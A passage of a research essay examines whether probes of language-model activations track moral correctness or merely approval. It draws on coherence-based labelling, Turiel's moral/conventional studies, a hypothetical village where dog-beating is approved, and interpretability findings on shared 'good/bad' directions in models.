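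Qiu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example in which 30 percent of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Mustard is more popular on burgers and ketchup is more popular on fries, at 35 percent each, but only 17.5 percent choose that combination. Mayonnaise on both is therefore the most coherent answer, although it is not the favourite for either food.

The same can happen with moral views. Suppose a model has learned that 90 percent of writers find most farming practices acceptable and label each practice "not wrong" with probability 0.9. The other 10 percent follow the sentience code and label each practice "wrong" with probability 0.98. The number of bits needed for each uniform set of labels depends on how many practices are in the dataset.

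| Farming practices | All "not wrong" | All "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.2 bits | 3.9 bits |
| 40 | 6.2 bits | 4.5 bits |

With 26 practices or more, the minority's verdicts take fewer bits than the majority's. The minority view is rarer, which adds about 3 bits once, but it is more predictable, which saves a little on every practice. ICM's own score switches to the minority's verdicts at only three practices, because two "wrong" labels are enough to suggest that the writer belongs to the minority. The search might still settle on the majority's verdicts, since it starts from random labels and changes them one at a time.

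If real models behave like this, labelling by coherence finds the most systematic viewpoint that is common enough in the text, rather than raw majority opinion or the coherent model of approval, which overrides as few verdicts as possible. Bootstrapping's tendency toward liberal answers could be an example of this.

This offers some hope, because moral reformers have often been more systematic than their contemporaries. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people recognised slavery as immoral by noticing that it contradicted principles of innate human rights. But a defender of slavery could also remove the contradiction by restricting those rights, and a fanatic can be as systematic as a reformer. Qiu and colleagues accept that it is an open question whether the information in a pretrained model is enough to single out one best equilibrium.

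One of their experiments shows that searching for coherence can also make the style of a model's answers more uniform. They repeatedly resampled a model's answers to 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions, each time given its other answers. The scientific answers became more like the emotional ones in style, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation". They chose this example because the effect was especially clear, and they measured style, not correctness.

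They also point out that a researcher can favour different properties by replacing the pretrained model. They suggest promoting good values by measuring compressibility with a model that already has them. Verdicts to which that model assigns low probability then take more bits to encode. The same procedure would work with a model trained on slaveholders' writings, and abolitionists' verdicts would then be among those that take more bits.

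## Tests on which correctness and approval could give different answers

None of the constraints so far refers to approval. A researcher could test whether a probe tracks approval by changing what people in a story approve of and checking whether the probe's output changes too. If beating dogs for fun is wrong whatever anyone thinks, a probe that classifies it as acceptable in a story where everyone approves has not found correctness. Psychologists have long used a similar question to study how people think about moral rules.

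### Rules that authority cannot change

In the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel began asking young children about two kinds of misbehaviour, one like hitting another child and the other like wearing pyjamas to school. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes the procedure. The researcher asks whether the act is wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the principal said there was no rule against it, and whether it would be wrong in other places and at other times. The child then explains why the act is wrong.

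By age four, most children think wearing pyjamas to school is fine if the principal allows it. They typically think hitting would be wrong even with the principal's permission, and they point to the harm it does.

A verdict is authority-independent if it stays the same when someone in charge permits the act. To turn this into a constraint, let x be the claim "It is wrong to push Tom off the swing", and let x′ be the same claim after the sentence "The principal has said that pushing is allowed":

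authority penalty = [p(x) − p(x′)]²

Outputs of 0.9 and 0.6 give a penalty of 0.09. The penalty makes sense only for moral rules, because permission can make it acceptable to wear pyjamas to school. The researcher therefore has to sort acts into moral and conventional ones first, probably using people's judgments.

Authority independence is also not a sign that a verdict is correct. The encyclopedia distinguishes whether a judgment is moral (rather than, say, legal or prudential) from whether it is true, and Turiel's questions address only the former. When Richard Shweder and colleagues used a similar test in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar, orthodox Hindus classed a widow's eating fish two or three times a week as a serious moral transgression, while Americans in Chicago saw nothing wrong with it. Turiel replied that the Hindus believed fish would arouse the widow's sexual appetite and lead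 her to offend her husband's spirit, so the two groups may have disagreed about the facts rather than morality. Even so, people can be mistaken about a rule and still think that no authority could change it.

### Permission to do harm

Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, objected that nearly all the harmful acts in this research were schoolyard examples. They surveyed 1,635 adults online about a wider range of acts. Each participant read two versions of one story and said whether the act in each was OK. In six sets of stories, an authority allowed the act in one version and prohibited it in the other.

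| Act | OK when allowed | OK when prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing commandos in training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

For many people, then, permission changes their judgment of a harmful act. But the results do not show that most people would defer to authority about harm. Of those who read about spanking, 56 percent objected even when it was allowed, and at least 51 percent must have objected in both versions. In the prohibited versions, the teacher also breaks the law and the sergeant also disobeys orders, so someone who thinks spanking is acceptable in itself could still object to the lawbreaking.

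*Attacking The Moral/Conventional Distinction* replies instead that the victims in the adult stories are wrongdoers, so the harm serves as punishment. People may think punishment needs permission but harming the innocent is wrong with or without it. This is plausible for spanking and whipping, but it does not explain why permission also raised acceptance of hitting and hair-pulling, the two schoolyard acts. The encyclopedia describes the wider dispute as unresolved.

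In these results, permission reverses the majority verdict on commando training and on hitting, so a feature that tracks the majority verdict would have an authority penalty of 1. Correctness might have the same penalty, since perhaps rough training is justified when the army has decided that soldiers need it and unjustified when the army has banned it. As with the new fishing hook, a researcher would have to settle the moral question before using the constraint to rule out approval.

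### If everyone approved of cruelty

Cruelty for its own sake is a clearer case, because it has no purpose that permission could make legitimate. In some versions of Turiel's task, participants judge whether torturing a puppy would still be harmful if everyone in the community thought it was OK, but a test of a probe has to use "wrong" instead of "harmful".

In the invented country of Velm, people tie up dogs at festivals and beat them for fun, and everyone there approves. A researcher gives a probe this story followed by the claim "It is wrong for the people of Velm to beat the dogs". The probe might have found any of four features.

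| Feature | What it represents | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Local approval | Whether people in Velm think the beatings are wrong | Not wrong |
| Readers' verdict | Whether real people would call the beatings wrong after reading the story | Wrong |
| Fixed approval | Whether real people disapprove of such beatings in their own world | Wrong |
| Correctness | Whether the beatings are wrong | Wrong |

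Only local approval gives a different verdict. (A relativist who thinks wrongness in a society depends on what its members disapprove of would change the last row to "Not wrong", making local approval correct.) Ruling out local approval is useful because predicting what a character from Velm will say next requires something like it. In the earlier experiments with Alice, CCS probes often followed the opinion of a character in the prompt.

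The readers' verdict and fixed approval can also differ from each other. In one of Kelly and colleagues' stories, a ship's officer has a drunken sailor whipped, either in 2004 or 300 years ago, when almost everyone thought whipping was appropriate. Many participants accepted the earlier whipping but not the modern one. The readers' verdict therefore depends partly on the customs of the time, whereas fixed approval applies people's view of whipping today to every period. The difference was much smaller for slavery, which 11 percent accepted in ancient Greece and Rome and 7 percent in the American South. A researcher could use these cases to find out which of the two forms of approval a probe follows, but would need a moral argument to show which form is closer to correctness.

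A feature that matches what people would say after reading a story differs from correctness only on stories that readers would judge wrongly. Making the story more ingenious, for example by imagining a drug that makes everyone enjoy cruelty, does not change this. To deliberately choose stories that readers would misjudge, a researcher would already need to know where people are mistaken.

### Approval as it actually is

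Philosophers have other reasons to consider definitions like fixed approval, even if it may look invented to pass the test. A response-dependent account defines a property by how suitable observers respond to it. For example, it might define red things as those that look red to normal observers in daylight. If everyone's eyes changed overnight so that ripe tomatoes looked grey, this definition would imply that tomatoes had stopped being red, though the tomatoes hadn't changed. A defender can avoid this by specifying observers as they actually are today.

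The same problem arises for value. Lewis (1989), in *Dispositional theories of value*, discussed an account on which values are, roughly, what we are disposed to value or, in his more careful version, what we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Read simply, this definition implies that cruelty would have been a value if we had been disposed to value it. Adding "as we actually are" removes that implication, because our actual dispositions then set the standard even for imagined societies. Smith (1989), in the same symposium as Lewis, offered a dispositional theory of rightness.

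A familiar objection is that this makes the worry harder to state but does not answer it. The people of Velm could adopt the same definition, and they would mean themselves by "people as they actually are". They could then truly say, in their sense of "wrong", that beating dogs is not wrong, and that it would not be wrong even if everyone in Velm came to hate it. The definition keeps both societies' verdicts fixed when opinions change, whether or not those verdicts are correct.

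Lewis asks who "we" are in the definition. For a language model, the most natural answer is the people who wrote its training text. A model that has learned their verdict on cruelty can apply it to any society that a prompt describes. This feature would therefore produce a steady verdict of "wrong" about Velm without anyone having to build fixed approval into the model.

To change fixed approval, a researcher would have to change the training text instead of the story. One model could learn from writers who condemn dogfights, and another from writers who enjoy them. If the feature in the second model marked dogfights as acceptable, it would probably represent the writers' approval. Marking them as wrong would rule out a direct match to the writers' verdicts, but the feature could still represent a coherent model of their approval. Those writers might condemn cruelty to horses and children,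 and the model could extend that objection to dogs. So even this expensive experiment might not separate correctness from every form of approval.

### Questions on which people are evenly split

Burns hoped that factual questions too hard for people would separate a model's own belief from what a human would say. The closest moral counterpart is a question that divides people. For example, 51 of 100 people might think it is wrong for a doctor to help a dying patient end their life when the patient asks, and 49 might think it is not. A feature for the share who call it wrong would then have a value of 0.51, while a feature for correctness could be close to 0 or 1 if the model had somehow worked out the answer.

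This test applies to the majority verdict too, even though 51 percent is still a majority, because a model that has not seen the poll must estimate the result. If its estimate is 51 percent, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the probability that a majority calls the act wrong is only about 58 percent. If its estimate is 60 percent, with the same standard deviation, the probability is about 98 percent. The researcher should therefore choose questions with an almost even split rather than questions that are merely controversial.

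People can also divide over a moral question because they disagree about the facts. Some opponents of assisted dying expect families to pressure patients, and some supporters do not. If the text leaves this open, a model with better information might confidently predict what people would say if they knew the facts. To avoid this, the text should state whether the patient is under any pressure.

Confidence on the remaining questions would still be weak evidence of correctness, because partisan features can be confident too. One method Canavan and colleagues tested, for example, labelled all the liberal answers correct. A feature for a party's platform might be confident on all of 100 contested questions. If the model represented the correct answers to 30 of them but not to another 40, and the last 30 had no correct answer, a feature for correctness would be confident on only the first 30.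 Choosing the most confident feature would then select the one for the party's platform.

A serious objection to the test is that some moral questions may have no answer. Perhaps nothing settles exactly how much inconvenience would excuse Ana from her promise. People may then split evenly because the case is borderline, and correctness would not favor either answer. The researcher can respond by looking for confidence on only some contested questions, but this also makes the test easier for the rivals to correctness to pass.

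Another objection is that a model might predict what people would say after deliberation, for example that 90 of the 100 people would accept the doctor's help after a month of well-informed discussion. A feature for that prediction would give a confident answer even though opinion today is split. Lewis's "ideal conditions" describe roughly this kind of approval.

A researcher could try to rule out this rival by organising real discussions and keeping only the questions that still divide people at the end. But those are also the questions most likely to have no answer, and filtering more strictly makes this problem worse.

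Another advantage of factual questions is that their answers can sometimes be checked later. For example, an experiment may show whether a model's confident answer to an unsolved problem in chemistry was right. There is no similar way to check a confident answer about assisted dying, so although the test can rule out features that follow today's divided opinion, it cannot show that a confident feature is correct.

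### Varying harm and approval separately

A researcher could examine a model's activations on four versions of a story about Velm. In two versions, the villagers beat a tied dog for fun, and in the other two they fly red kites. In one version of each pair, everyone approves of the activity, and in the other, everyone disapproves.

A probe might respond to the word "disapproves" without registering what it refers to. To prevent this, both versions should contain the same words. One could end with "Everyone approves of this custom and disapproves of the new bridge", and the other with "Everyone disapproves of this custom and approves of the new bridge". Each text then ends with the claim "The custom is wrong". The researcher records the hidden state at the last token and measures how far it lies along the direction under test. If 0 means "not wrong" and 1 means "wrong", the candidates predict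 these scores:

| Feature | Beating, approved | Beating, disapproved | Kites, approved | Kites, disapproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local approval | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Readers' verdict | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed approval | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correctness | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two averages summarise the results. Let B and K be the scores for beating and kites, with a subscript for approved (a) or disapproved (d):

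effect of harm = ½[(Bₐ + B_d) − (Kₐ + K_d)]

effect of disapproval = ½[(B_d + K_d) − (Bₐ + Kₐ)]

If beating scores 0.7 where it is approved of and 0.9 where it is disapproved of, and the corresponding scores for kites are 0.1 and 0.3, the effect of harm is ½(1.6 − 0.4) = 0.6 and the effect of disapproval is ½(1.2 − 0.8) = 0.2. If the scores tracked only local approval, these effects would be 0 and 1, so this result would count strongly against that explanation.

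The remaining 0.2 would be harder to interpret. The direction might mix local approval with something else, but a feature for correctness could also respond a little to disapproval. If a whole village condemns flying kites, the kites may cause trouble that the story leaves out, and upsetting all one's neighbours can be inconsiderate in itself. The researcher could reduce this effect by stating that the kites do no damage and that the villagers who dislike them never see them.

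Another pair of stories could separate wrongness from harm. In these, a vet causes a dog the same amount of pain to save its life. A feature for harm should still score 1, while features for the readers' verdict, fixed approval and correctness should score 0.

No version of this design would distinguish those last three features, because they predict the same score in every cell. A perfect result would fit approval as well as correctness. The researcher could also add the direction to the model's activations and see whether the model's verdicts change. A change would show that the direction influences what the model says, but any of the three features could have that influence.

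### Whether models have a separate moral feature

These tests assume that a feature for moral wrongness exists, which Liga and colleagues' experiments give some reason to doubt. They wrote pairs of phrases in which one version is better than the other, and kept the 227 pairs that five annotators classified as intended. Some pairs involve morality (comforting or mocking a crying child), and others prudence (inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip), etiquette, aesthetics or evidence.

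The ten attention heads that Liga and colleagues located in each of 14 models contributed similarly to the models' preferences on all these standards. Removing the heads' output reduced the preference for the better version by about a fifth to a quarter, and by at least as much on non-moral standards as on moral ones. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, which the researchers had not written, removing the heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37 to 39 percent, compared with 1 to 3 percent for ten random heads.

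The models also seem to use the same direction for moral and non-moral good and bad. The researchers computed the average difference between the acceptable and unacceptable versions of the non-moral pairs and added it to the hidden state. In all 14 models, this made evaluations of moral phrases more favourable too.

These shared heads seem to respond to whether something is good or bad in a broad sense, which is neither approval nor moral correctness. In a control experiment where the prompt did not contain the word "morally", the heads had the same share of the effect on phrases such as "Winning the raffle at the village fair" and "Losing the raffle at the village fair" as on phrases about prudence or manners. This counts against interpreting the heads as a general detector of approval, because people disapprove of thefts, rude remarks and foolish risks, but nobody disapproves of losing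 a raffle.

Other apparent moral features turned out to respond to a single word. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In one small Llama model, they found 91 directions that were active on moral prompts but not on neutral ones. The moral prompts ended in "morally" and the neutral ones in words such as "typically". When the researchers swapped the endings, average activity fell from 0.150 to 0.007 on the moral prompts and rose from 0.001 to 0.096 on the neutral ones. A researcher who compared only the original prompts could easily have mistaken these directions for a representation of morality.

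However, the models do represent whether an issue is moral. Liga and colleagues wrote pairs that differ only in who bears the risk, such as driving off without fastening "your child's seatbelt" or "your own seatbelt". A classifier trained on the models' hidden states identified the moral member of 90 percent of these pairs. In seven of the eight models tested, removing the direction associated with moral words weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11 percent and affected other verdicts less or not at all. So a model could represent moral wrongness by combining "this is bad" with "this is a moral matter", without a separate feature for it. A linear probe might then find only the general sense of "bad".

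*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports separable directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Adding these directions changes the models' moral answers in predictable ways. To isolate moral content, the researchers compared moral violations with breaches of social convention, following Turiel's distinction. This is a better control than neutral text because both sets describe somebody breaking a norm. But people usually disapprove of moral violations more strongly, so the difference between the sets could partly reflect the strength of disapproval. Despite the apparent conflict, the findings are also compatible with Liga and colleagues' results, because a model can distinguish kinds of moral concern and still use shared mechanisms to reach a verdict.

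The six directions that Reblitz-Richardson found for categories of moral concern also partly overlap. Their average cosine similarity was 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. Reblitz-Richardson notes that this shared part could reflect emotional intensity rather than morality. Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas, including one about a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. The probes distinguished dilemmas from neutral sentences with 94.2 percent accuracy, but they learned only that distinction, so they can't be used to judge whether the nurse acted rightly.

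In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained probes on verdicts themselves, using the five parts of ETHICS and six models. If the models had a single direction for acceptable and unacceptable, a probe trained on one part should have worked about equally well on the others. Instead, probes trained on duties worked partly on virtues, while in Llama 3.3 70B those trained on commonsense morality did little better than chance on justice. The probes' confidence stayed high even when they failed. These results are weaker evidence against a shared direction than they seem, because Xu and colleagues later found that their probes relied partly on surface features of the templates, which differ between the parts of ETHICS. Liga and colleagues kept the form of their phrases constant, so their evidence for a shared direction is stronger,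 at least for short phrases.

All four studies varied the kind of act or the kind of standard, but none varied what the people in a story approve of. The shared direction would be a good one to test first in the Velm experiment. If it varied with the villagers' opinion of the beatings, a probe that relied on it could classify cruelty differently whenever a prompt described people who enjoy cruelty.
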